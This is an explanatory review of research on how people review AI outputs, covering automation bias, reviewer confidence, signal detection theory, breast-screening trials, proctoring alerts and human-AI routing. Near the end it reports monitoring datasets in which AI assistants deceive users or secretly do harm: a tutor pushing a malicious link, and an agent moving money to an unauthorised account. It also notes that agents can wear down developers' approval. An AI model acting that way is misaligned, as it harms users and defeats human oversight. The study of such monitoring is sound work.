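The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test with only right suggestions would not have shown the value of experience. The suggestions were right on 70% of the last 40 scans, so the break-even ratio was 2.3. If the figures in the table hold for those scans, the very experienced radiologists had a ratio of about 2.6 and the inexperienced ones about 1, so only the most experienced group improved on the suggestions.

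A grade with no explanation was enough to mislead most of these readers, so persuasive writing can't be the only reason people accept wrong outputs. A short run of good results may explain much of the effect. Its size could be quite different in a real clinic, because the kinds of mistakes and how often they occur would depend on the product.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than no advice did. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check.

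Most comparisons of doctors with and without a language model mix the effects of its good and bad advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial to measure the effect of bad advice from ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* explains that the trial compares doctors exposed to erroneous recommendations with doctors whose AI advice is free of errors. Both groups have an assistant, so a difference in their diagnoses can be attributed to the errors. The doctors have also had training in AI and can choose whether to use the model, so the trial tests whether these two common safeguards are enough to protect against the model's mistakes.

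### Confidence that rises either way

A reviewer who accepts a wrong answer but remains unsure of it can still flag the case for a colleague, but the experiments suggest that this often won't happen. Si and colleagues converted their workers' confidence to a scale from 0 to 1. When the workers had evidence or an explanation to read, their average confidence in wrong judgements was above 0.6. People who had read the passages had good reason to be more confident than people who had read only explanations, but they were more confident in their wrong judgements as well as their right ones.

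AI assistance can also affect how people judge their own abilities. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research including two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 participants solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first study, people who used a language model scored about 3 points above a normal baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People tend to overestimate themselves without AI too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the assistance.

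In tests without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most. Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern weakened or disappeared among people using an AI model. Koch suggests that people judge their ability by the quality of the finished work, which the AI makes more uniform. If this also happens in review work, a manager can't rely on reviewers' self-assessments to show who needs help.

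*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Koch, Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 301 participants in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. A model may assign a low probability to an answer and still explain it at length in assured prose, so the reader doesn't see the uncertainty.

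An AI's stated confidence can also affect how confident people are in their own judgements. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence tracked the AI's expressed confidence. The effect lasted after the AI was removed, and immediate feedback on their answers only partly reduced it. This influence can mislead people when the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the trivia tournament, the agents' confidence scores did little better than chance at identifying the right answer when the team and the agents disagreed.

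These studies cover a narrow set of tasks, and Koch calls for more research in programming, clinical work and ordinary workplaces. Still, their results suggest that the over-confident reviewer in the invented example, who felt 85% sure of every extra answer, is realistic.

### Reviewers who resist, and those who resist too much

Skilled and motivated people often reject bad advice. The trivia teams kept their right answers 98% of the time. When the two agents disagreed, the teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. The teams also learned which agents to distrust. In another part of the game, agents could answer for a team unless the team muted them, and eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active.

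These players had advantages that many reviewers lack. They knew the subject, committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and could discuss each decision with teammates. They also saw the agents succeed and fail over several rounds.

The over-reliance rate of 1.7% leaves out a common way that teams accepted wrong answers. In about half of all decisions, teams had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had. They then adopted an agent's answer 96% of the time, and the AI was right in only 73% of these cases. So roughly a quarter of the adopted answers were probably wrong, but few would have counted as over-reliance, because the teams had seldom given up a right answer of their own.

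Adopting these answers was a good strategy in this part of the game because wrong answers carried no penalty, but it would be bad practice for a lawyer checking a contract. The answer threshold is meant to prevent reviewers with no view of their own from passing on an answer that has a 27% chance of being wrong.

Deferring when unsure may explain some earlier successes too. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that people did well by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest, not by questioning the model closely, as it had seemed. That strategy works only as long as people know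 things the model doesn't.

Too much confidence in one's own knowledge causes the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. The tournament shows the same pattern. When a team was wrong and an agent had offered the right answer, the team kept its own answer 16.9% of the time if it was confident, but only 1.1% of the time if it was unsure. When Si and colleagues' workers rejected a correct explanation, they were most often relying on memory or a guess. One accepted a false claim about a music room in Alcatraz because they seemed to remember it from a tour.

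Self-confidence can help too. In a survey of 319 office professionals that Koch also describes, people who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically about its output, while people with more confidence in their own abilities reported examining it more actively. Because these are self-reports, they may reflect how people see themselves more than how they work.

The usual evidence that doctors rely too little on AI is the trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which the model alone scored far higher than the doctors who could consult it. But the doctors may have scored lower because they asked it less useful questions than the researchers did, not because they rejected good answers. Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial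 in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors also receive training in AI.

Whether reviewers make more errors by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones also depends on how often the AI is right. The workers who read GPT-3.5's explanations accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts and rejected 13% of its right ones. With the model right on 78 of 100 claims, that makes about 14 wrong verdicts accepted and 10 right ones rejected. At the same rates, a model that was right on 95 claims would have about 3 wrong verdicts accepted and 12 right ones rejected. The rates would probably change with a better model, but rejecting right answers can become the larger source of error even if reviewers remain just as easy to persuade.

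## How the AI's misses and false alarms affect what the reviewer catches

Software that detects problems, such as suspicious areas on a scan or bugs in a program, can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. Its developers can trade one mistake for the other by changing how much evidence a flag requires. That setting determines what the software flags for the reviewer, and it can also change how carefully the reviewer checks everything else.

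### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two properties of any person or system that sorts cases into "yes" and "no". Sensitivity, also called discrimination, is the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. The criterion is the amount of evidence needed to say "yes", so someone with a lenient criterion says "yes" readily.

Researchers measure both properties from two rates. The hit rate is the share of real problems that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

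d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Software that flags 84% of problems and 16% of harmless cases has a d′ of about 2. Flagging at random gives a d′ of 0 because the two rates are equal.

The table shows what happens when software with a d′ of 2 checks 1,000 items, 100 of which have a problem. Only the criterion changes between rows.

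| Criterion | Problems flagged | Problems missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 93 | 7 | 278 | 25% |
| Middle | 84 | 16 | 143 | 37% |
| Strict | 50 | 50 | 20 | 71% |

With the lenient setting, the reviewer mostly dismisses false alarms. With the strict setting, they have a short and fairly reliable list but must search 930 unflagged items for the other 50 problems. A perfect reviewer would finish with the same result either way, but for a real reviewer, the better setting depends on whether they are better at dismissing false alarms or at finding problems the AI missed.

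Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, which statisticians also call recall. To avoid confusing this with the ability to tell cases apart, the rest of this section calls that ability d′ and the medical measure "the share of cancers caught."

### Marking faces in video

An organisation may have to blur every face in every frame before it can share video of the public, because a face missed in one frame can identify that person throughout the recording. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, tested which AI setting helps most with this work. They split 78 professional annotators into three equal groups, which all marked faces in the same 24 30-second clips.

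One group worked without AI. Another corrected boxes drawn by a "restrained" AI, which used only faces that its detector scored at 0.8 or more out of 1. The third corrected boxes drawn by a "zealous" AI, which accepted scores as low as 0.01. To avoid overwhelming the annotators with false alarms, the zealous AI merged overlapping boxes and dropped any face that appeared for fewer than ten frames in a row.

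| Group | F1 of the AI alone | F1 after human work | Hours per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| Restrained AI | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| Zealous AI | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

The zealous AI's initial boxes were worse, but the reviewers who used it reached the same F1 in 20% less time and had higher recall. Their precision was presumably a little lower, which matters less here because mistakenly blurring an object such as a lampshade does no harm.

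The zealous AI saved time because the annotation tool let annotators remove a false face from the whole clip with two clicks, whereas they had to draw a missing face and adjust it over many frames. It saved time on clips with two or more faces, but no significant time on clips with about one, where the tool already made tracking easy. It was also the only AI that significantly raised the recall of less experienced annotators above that of their unaided peers.

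Everyone then marked 12 more clips without AI. People who had spent two or three weeks with the restrained AI had practised adding missing faces, but they were slower than both other groups, mainly because novices were slow on crowded clips. They also had lower recall than people who had worked with the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that this group had come to accept the restrained AI's incomplete marking as good enough.

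That explanation is plausible but hard to separate from another one. The two AIs also used different software to track faces across frames, and the researchers had designed only the zealous AI's version for human correction. The restrained group could have picked up bad habits from working with awkward boxes, whatever the threshold. Both groups had used AI, so the difference in recall may also partly reflect a benefit from the zealous system.

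### Clinicians who searched less

Medical notes are a harder test, because a wrong suggestion is less obvious than a box around the wrong object in an image. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians, most of them still medical students, to find the medical terms in patients' notes and match each to one of more than 400,000 standard labels. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or mental status.

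In the first stage, the clinicians chose the terms themselves. Five then had to search for each label, while the others also saw ten suggestions. For seven of the clinicians, the researchers had deliberately removed the right label from some of the suggestion lists.

When the software was unable to suggest the right label, these seven clinicians noticed and searched for it 82% of the time. When the researchers had removed a label that the software would normally have found, the clinicians searched only 73% of the time. They labelled 53% of those terms correctly, compared with 76% for the other groups, including the people who had no suggestions at all. They seem to have learned which labels the software could find, and to have taken the absence of an expected label as evidence that it didn't exist. For "echo", some settled for "ultrasonography" when a search would have found "echocardiogram".

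In the second stage, the software marked and labeled many of the terms in advance. The clinicians accepted over 99% of the suggestions that were entirely right, and typically let through only 17% of the wrong labels on correctly marked terms. But clinicians who were given suggestions marked a median of 58% of the less obvious terms that the software had left unmarked, compared with 74% for clinicians who worked without suggestions.

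Only three people worked without suggestions in this stage, so the comparison between groups is weak. Each person's change from the first stage to the second gives better evidence. The share of less obvious terms that people marked rose by an average of 4% among those without suggestions and fell by 12% among those with them. Nobody seems to have noticed the fall. One clinician, whose share dropped from 63% to 37%, reported double-checking for unmarked parts.

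The suggestions still raised the total number of terms found. Out of every 100 terms, the software marked about 76. Based on the reported medians, clinicians with suggestions ended up with about 75 of those and 14 of the other 24, while clinicians without suggestions found about 68 and 18. The suggestions therefore led clinicians to find roughly seven more of the terms the software marked and four fewer of the terms it missed. A test that reported only overall recall would not have shown this loss.

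The software also gave one group false alarms, such as a mark on the word "sister", and the group kept a third of them on average. Levy and colleagues conclude that pre-filled marks should favour precision over recall, the opposite of what worked for video. The difference is probably that the video annotators rejected bad suggestions more reliably. They could see that a box contained no face, whereas clinicians often accepted a mark with a single click. But the clinicians also stopped looking for unmarked terms, and a stricter setting would leave more terms unmarked. To choose the setting well, an organisation needs to measure how often its own reviewers accept false alarms and how often they miss unmarked terms.

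Code is closer to the video case, because a reviewer can often test a supposed bug by reading or running the line. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports on CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into the code so that the researchers knew what there was to find. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the people paid to review the code, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People who used its criticisms caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms. The models are now several generations old, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

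### Breast screening

In breast screening, most of the people examined are healthy, and confirming a suspicion means calling a woman back for more tests. Radiologists began using computer-aided detection in the early 2000s. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems put too many marks on healthy tissue. A large analysis of ordinary practices found that the systems did not improve accuracy and made some measures worse. False marks are a serious problem because so few of the women screened have cancer. If six women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer, software that wrongly marks a tenth of the healthy scans produces about 99 false alarms for at most six correct ones.

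The systems that replaced them learn from large collections of scans. The largest randomised trial covered here is MASAI, in Sweden, which assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, and a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives the detection rates.

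| MASAI result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The AI reduced the number of scan readings by 44%.

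The false-alarm rate stayed at 1.5%, so the radiologists didn't catch more cancers simply by calling more women back. An interim analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise found that 2.2% of women were called back with AI and 2.0% without. Because the hit rate rose and the false-alarm rate didn't, d′ increased from about 2.8 to 3.0. The trial can't show how much of this increase came from the marks and how much from giving the riskiest scans a second reader.

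The share of cancers caught is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI support raised this share mainly by finding more cancers at screening, an extra 1.4 per 1,000 women. Interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within about two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The position paper argues for a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Mortality results would be better evidence, but Ciurescu and colleagues note that these are not yet available.

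MASAI's increase in detection is also larger than the average. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screenings and found almost no change in the number of cancers detected (a ratio of 1.01) or women called back (1.00). These averages combine quite different ways of using AI, and results from individual programmes vary more. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites a fall in the number of women called back of 20.5% in Denmark and 4% in a Swedish study.

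A rise in false alarms can cancel out the time AI saves. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that calling back 5.5% of women instead of 3.2% would raise radiologists' workload for those women from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years, an increase larger than the time saved by replacing one of the two readers with AI.

### When radiologists overrule a correct alarm

Reviewers can remove most of an AI's false alarms, but may also remove correct alarms. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured both effects on old scans from two London screening centres. They compared the two original human readers with a pairing of the first reader and Google's AI. In British screening, arbitration resolves disagreements between readers about whether to call a woman back. At one of the two centres,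 it also covered cases in which both readers wanted to call the woman back. Pairs of experienced readers did the arbitration for the study.

The 45,602 women had at least three years of follow-up, so the researchers knew who had later developed cancer. The table shows how many cases at least one reader had flagged before arbitration, and how many were still flagged afterwards.

| | AI and one reader: before | After | Two human readers: before | After |
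|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |

Before arbitration, adding the AI more than doubled the share of later cancers flagged. Most of that advantage disappeared when people reviewed the flags, leaving the two arrangements with nearly the same results. The 100% in the first row is not very informative, because human readers had originally found those cancers.

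Arbitration was still useful. In the AI arrangement, it spared about 3,900 healthy women a call-back but dismissed about 120 cancers that a reader or the AI had flagged. This trade is worthwhile if missing the chance to find a cancer early is less than about 33 times as bad as calling back a healthy woman. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and the value of the trade also depends on how many of those cancers further tests would have confirmed at the time.

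The arbitrators often had good reason to dismiss a correct alarm. Warren and colleagues examined 84 women with cancers of known location whom the AI had flagged but the arbitrators had cleared. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a reader who saw nothing suspicious there was right about that spot. In 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas, and the false marks may have made the correct one less believable. In 24, it had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still disagreed. Correct alarms are hardest to accept when no radiologist can yet see the cancer, although the AI also has the most to add in those cases.

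### Why rare errors get through

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, partly because a stricter criterion for flagging a case then makes sense. The break-even ratio for repairs and damage (the number of sound cases for each error, adjusted for the harm done by each kind of mistake) also applies to single cases. To minimize the total harm from mistakes, a reviewer should flag a case only if the evidence is more than that many times as likely to come from an error as from a sound case. If half the cases contain an error and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the ratio is 1. If only one case in 100 contains an error, the ratio is 99, and some evidence that would justify a flag at the higher error rate is too weak. The table applies this rule to a reviewer whose ability is the same in every row (a d′ of 2).

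| Share of cases with an error | Errors caught | Sound cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

In the last row, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes possible at that level of ability but lets nine out of ten errors through. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule's ratio returns to 1, and the reviewer again catches 84% of errors but also flags 16% of the sound cases.

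People behave somewhat like this, though they don't work out the ratios. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare, which can do more harm than a strict criterion because a person who stops looking never sees the evidence.

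This is another reason a repair rate measured on an older AI model may not hold for a better one. As a system's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, its errors fall from one case in 10 to one in 100. The reviewer in the table would then catch 10% of the errors instead of 46%, even if the remaining errors were no harder to spot.

### False cheating alerts and routine approval

Reviewers can also miss a rare false alarm. If the alerts they see are usually correct, they have reason to uphold the next one, and may do so even when it is wrong. The Duolingo English Test, an online exam used in university admissions, tested this on the proctors who check recordings for cheating. One of its detectors looks for typing patterns that suggest a person is copying a text instead of composing an answer. The experiment was published in October 2025 as *When Machines Mislead*, and Angel Ortmann Lee, an engineer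 on the exam's security team, describes it in a 2026 talk, *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*.

The researchers added false copying alerts at particular moments in old sessions without cheating, then mixed these sessions into the proctors' ordinary work. The proctors upheld half of the false alerts, even though they regularly scored above 90% on accuracy checks. Those scores did little to reveal this problem, perhaps because the checks contained few false alerts.

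The company then changed its instructions to tell proctors that an alert was only preliminary and that they must find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. After the change, proctors rejected an estimated 71% of false alerts, up from 50%, but also 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9%.

According to signal detection theory, if the proctors had only become more reluctant to uphold alerts, rejecting 71% of the false ones would have meant rejecting about 22% of the genuine ones. They rejected 13%, and their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.7. This suggests that the instruction made them examine the video more effectively as well as making them more reluctant to uphold alerts. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers compared one study with a later one instead of assigning proctors to the instructions at random.

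The new instructions produce a gain of 21 points on false alerts and a loss of 4 points on genuine ones, so they reduce mistakes overall if more than about 16% of alerts in actual use are false. If a false accusation is worse than an undetected cheat, they are worthwhile at a lower percentage. The invented alerts may have been easier to reject than real false alarms, because they pointed to sessions that the detector had classified as normal. A real false alarm would more often involve someone whose typing was unusual.

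Lee sees a similar risk with AI agents that write software. An agent may present one huge change across many files, which a developer approves now and intends to read later. Or it may ask permission for every small step until the developer clicks "yes" out of habit. We can't tell from approval rates alone whether a developer is paying attention. If one request in 200 is harmful, a developer who rejects only the harmful ones approves 99.5% of all requests, and one who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100%.

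## Choosing which cases a person sees

An organisation can route some cases to a person and let the AI decide the rest alone, instead of having a person check every output. Routing improves accuracy only if the person does better than the AI on the cases they receive, and such cases can be scarce and hard to find.

### Setting a threshold

In the simplest kind of routing, the AI gives each case an answer and a confidence score. A developer tries different confidence thresholds on cases with known answers and picks the one that gives the best combined result. The AI's answer then stands when its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise, a person answers the case.

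Developers can get the score in several ways. They can prompt a language model to rate its own confidence, or run the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses the length of the model's written reasoning, because models tend to produce longer reasoning on questions they get wrong.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, describe a system for motion-triggered wildlife cameras, most of whose pictures contain no animal. The AI scores each picture from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal). Doubtful pictures may fall anywhere in between, so the system sends a person every picture that scores between a lower and an upper threshold. The researchers estimate that if about 1% of pictures fall in this band, reviewing a month's pictures would take at most 3 hours instead of about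 300. The AI was right on 97.8% of the pictures it handled itself and 57.7% of those it sent to a person, so the scores did identify pictures it was more likely to get wrong.

But it doesn't follow that a person would do better on them. The effect of routing on accuracy is:

gain = share of cases sent × (person's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)

If 10% of cases go to someone who is right on 70% of them, and the AI would have been right on 60%, overall accuracy rises by one percentage point. The person's accuracy on the other cases doesn't matter. Someone who is less accurate than the AI overall can therefore still help, while a more accurate person can do harm if they are given cases the AI handles better.

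### Learned deferral

A simple confidence threshold ignores how well a person would do on each case. Suppose an AI has 60% confidence in its reading of a smudged date that hardly anyone could make out, and 80% confidence in its reading of a sarcastic comment that almost anyone would understand. With a threshold of 70%, a person sees the date but not the comment, even though they are more likely to be able to help with the comment.

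Learned deferral tries to avoid this by training the router on the person's past answers as well as the AI's. When all errors are equally bad, the ideal rule is to send a case to the person if the person is more likely than the AI to be right about it (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*). Bondi and colleagues trace the approach to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who used deferral to make a classifier fairer and more accurate, and to Mozannar and Sontag, who worked out how to train one model to predict and defer together.

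To apply this rule, the router has to estimate where the person is better and where the AI is. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that these estimates must be finer when the person is more expert, and that making them may be impossible when the person uses information the system doesn't have. For example, a doctor who has treated a patient for years may know something that changes the diagnosis, but a router that has only the scan can't identify those patients. They also point out that a router that needed a full description of both the person and the AI could make the predictions itself, which would make the team unnecessary.

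Zellinger and Thomson have a more practical objection to learned deferral, which adapts the AI to the person. Few organisations can retrain a very large model that they only rent, so Zellinger and Thomson would rather choose people to suit the model. For example, a hiring test for mathematicians should contain only the kind of problem the model fails on, because a brilliant candidate might get bored and do badly on routine questions.

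### Four extra right answers in 952

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of routing covered here, using 1,886 questions from nine datasets. Two datasets (FACTS Search and SimpleQA Verified) contain factual questions, one (QuALITY) tests comprehension of long stories, and three (Big-Bench, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam) consist of puzzles or very hard academic questions. The other three (Hidden Agenda, SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies) contain transcripts of an AI assistant that may be deceiving someone or secretly doing harm, and the task is to judge whether its behaviour is suspicious.

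GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers recruited 424 people online and kept the answers of the 420 who passed attention checks. At least three people answered each question, and they could search the web. GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of the SimpleQA questions right, which left almost nothing to correct, so the researchers dropped that dataset from the routing tests. They set their thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and measured the results on the other 952.

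In the table, "people" means the majority answer. Under "perfect routing", a question counts as right if either the people or the AI got it right.

| Dataset | Questions | People | AI | Routing | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| QuALITY | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| Big-Bench | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.4% |
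| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |

Routing added 0.4 points, or four right answers, three in FACTS Search and one in GPQA Diamond. The GPQA answer is doubtful because the right answer there was always the first option, and people picked the first option unusually often. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the result is compatible with no gain.

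Perfect routing would have added 8.9 points, because people were right and the AI was wrong on 85 questions. The router sent only nine of these to people. The AI's average confidence in each group of questions helps explain why it sent so few.

| Who was right | Questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| AI only | 266 | 77% |
| People only | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

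The AI was least confident about the questions that nobody got right. With a low confidence threshold, people therefore see mostly those questions, and with a higher one they also see many that only the AI can answer. Even if the researchers had chosen the best single threshold after seeing the results, accuracy would have reached only 69.5%.

On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This matters because these transcripts made up a fifth of the questions but a third of those that only people got right. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed an assistant coaxing someone to give away a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats such as disguised links. In FACTS Search, all the AI errors that people could correct were on questions that needed a single lookup. People tended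 to fail on questions that required several facts in a row.

A router could choose which cases a person sees by the kind of question instead of the AI's confidence. This idea needs testing on new questions, because the researchers found these patterns by reading the disagreements afterwards, and some of the groups were very small.

### Harder cases for people too

Cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Zellinger and Thomson call the resulting loss "accuracy drag". To measure how people did on such cases, Xu and colleagues selected the questions in each dataset on which the AI was least confident (the lowest tenth, or the lowest fifth for Big-Bench). They selected 191 questions and used 122 of them for testing.

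The majority answer was right on 35.2% of those 122 questions, compared with 49.9% of the whole test set. Some of that drop comes from the larger share of Big-Bench puzzles. If people had done as well as usual on each dataset, they would have scored about 45% on this mix of questions, so the mix leaves roughly ten points of the drop unexplained. The AI scored 37.7% on the same questions, so sending all of them to people would have made the system slightly worse.

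The researchers tried two ways of helping people with these questions. In the first, 46 people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered each one, and gave each answer a confidence score. The 59 people in this group had to answer only the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

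The table gives the number of right answers, using the majority answer wherever people took part.

| Dataset | Questions | AI alone | People unaided | Two suggestions | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Big-Bench | 46 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
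| Three deception sets | 17 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 46 | 43 | 47 | 36 |

The paper's headline result for the two suggestions is larger because it is based on individual answers. People were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with it, just above the AI's 37.7%. The accuracy of majority answers rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%, one question more than the AI got right.

About two-thirds of the individual gain came from questions the AI answered correctly. People's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on those questions, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on questions the AI got wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. That is enough to bring people up to the AI's accuracy, but an organisation could get the same accuracy by using the AI alone.

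The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by pointing to something a reader had missed in a long story. They hurt when they offered a shortcut through tedious work. The full set of 191 questions included 30 from FACTS. On eight of those 30, the majority of people without suggestions answered correctly, but the majority of those shown two wrong suggestions answered incorrectly.

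### When splitting the question loses the point

Subtasks worked well for factual questions that required several separate lookups, because a person could search for one missing fact at a time. They also seemed to help with long stories, where the number of right answers rose from 6 to 10. But GPT-5-mini sent people only 0.5% of those subtasks and also got 10 right on its own, so the improvement is almost no evidence about the effect of human review.

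The GPQA questions often required weighing several pieces of expert knowledge at once. On some of them, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with high confidence and sent nothing to a person, so the procedure could not catch its wrong answer.

The deception results were worse. The paper's detailed results show that accuracy fell to zero on these datasets, although its introduction lists a gain of "+0pp". In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks.

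Random guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the final answers presumably didn't address the question. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious parts highlighted. Both ideas seem sensible, but they haven't tested either.

### Why routing worked better for fact-checking

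An earlier study gave more reason for optimism. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

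The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority verdict of several people was right on 80.6%. When people took over the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less, accuracy rose to 89.3%. People were right on 71.3% of those 280 sentences and the AI on 60.5%. By the formula above, this difference of 10.8 points on 15% of the cases comes to 1.6 points, which is the whole gain.

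The researchers then varied what people saw on the low-confidence sentences. Search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, worked best. They raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% where the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong.

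With the evidence on screen, the combined accuracy was 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that, because people who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join this one. When Jain and colleagues later tested practised people without any help, routing gave 90.3%, about halfway between the two earlier results. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full answer with its confidence made people less accurate.

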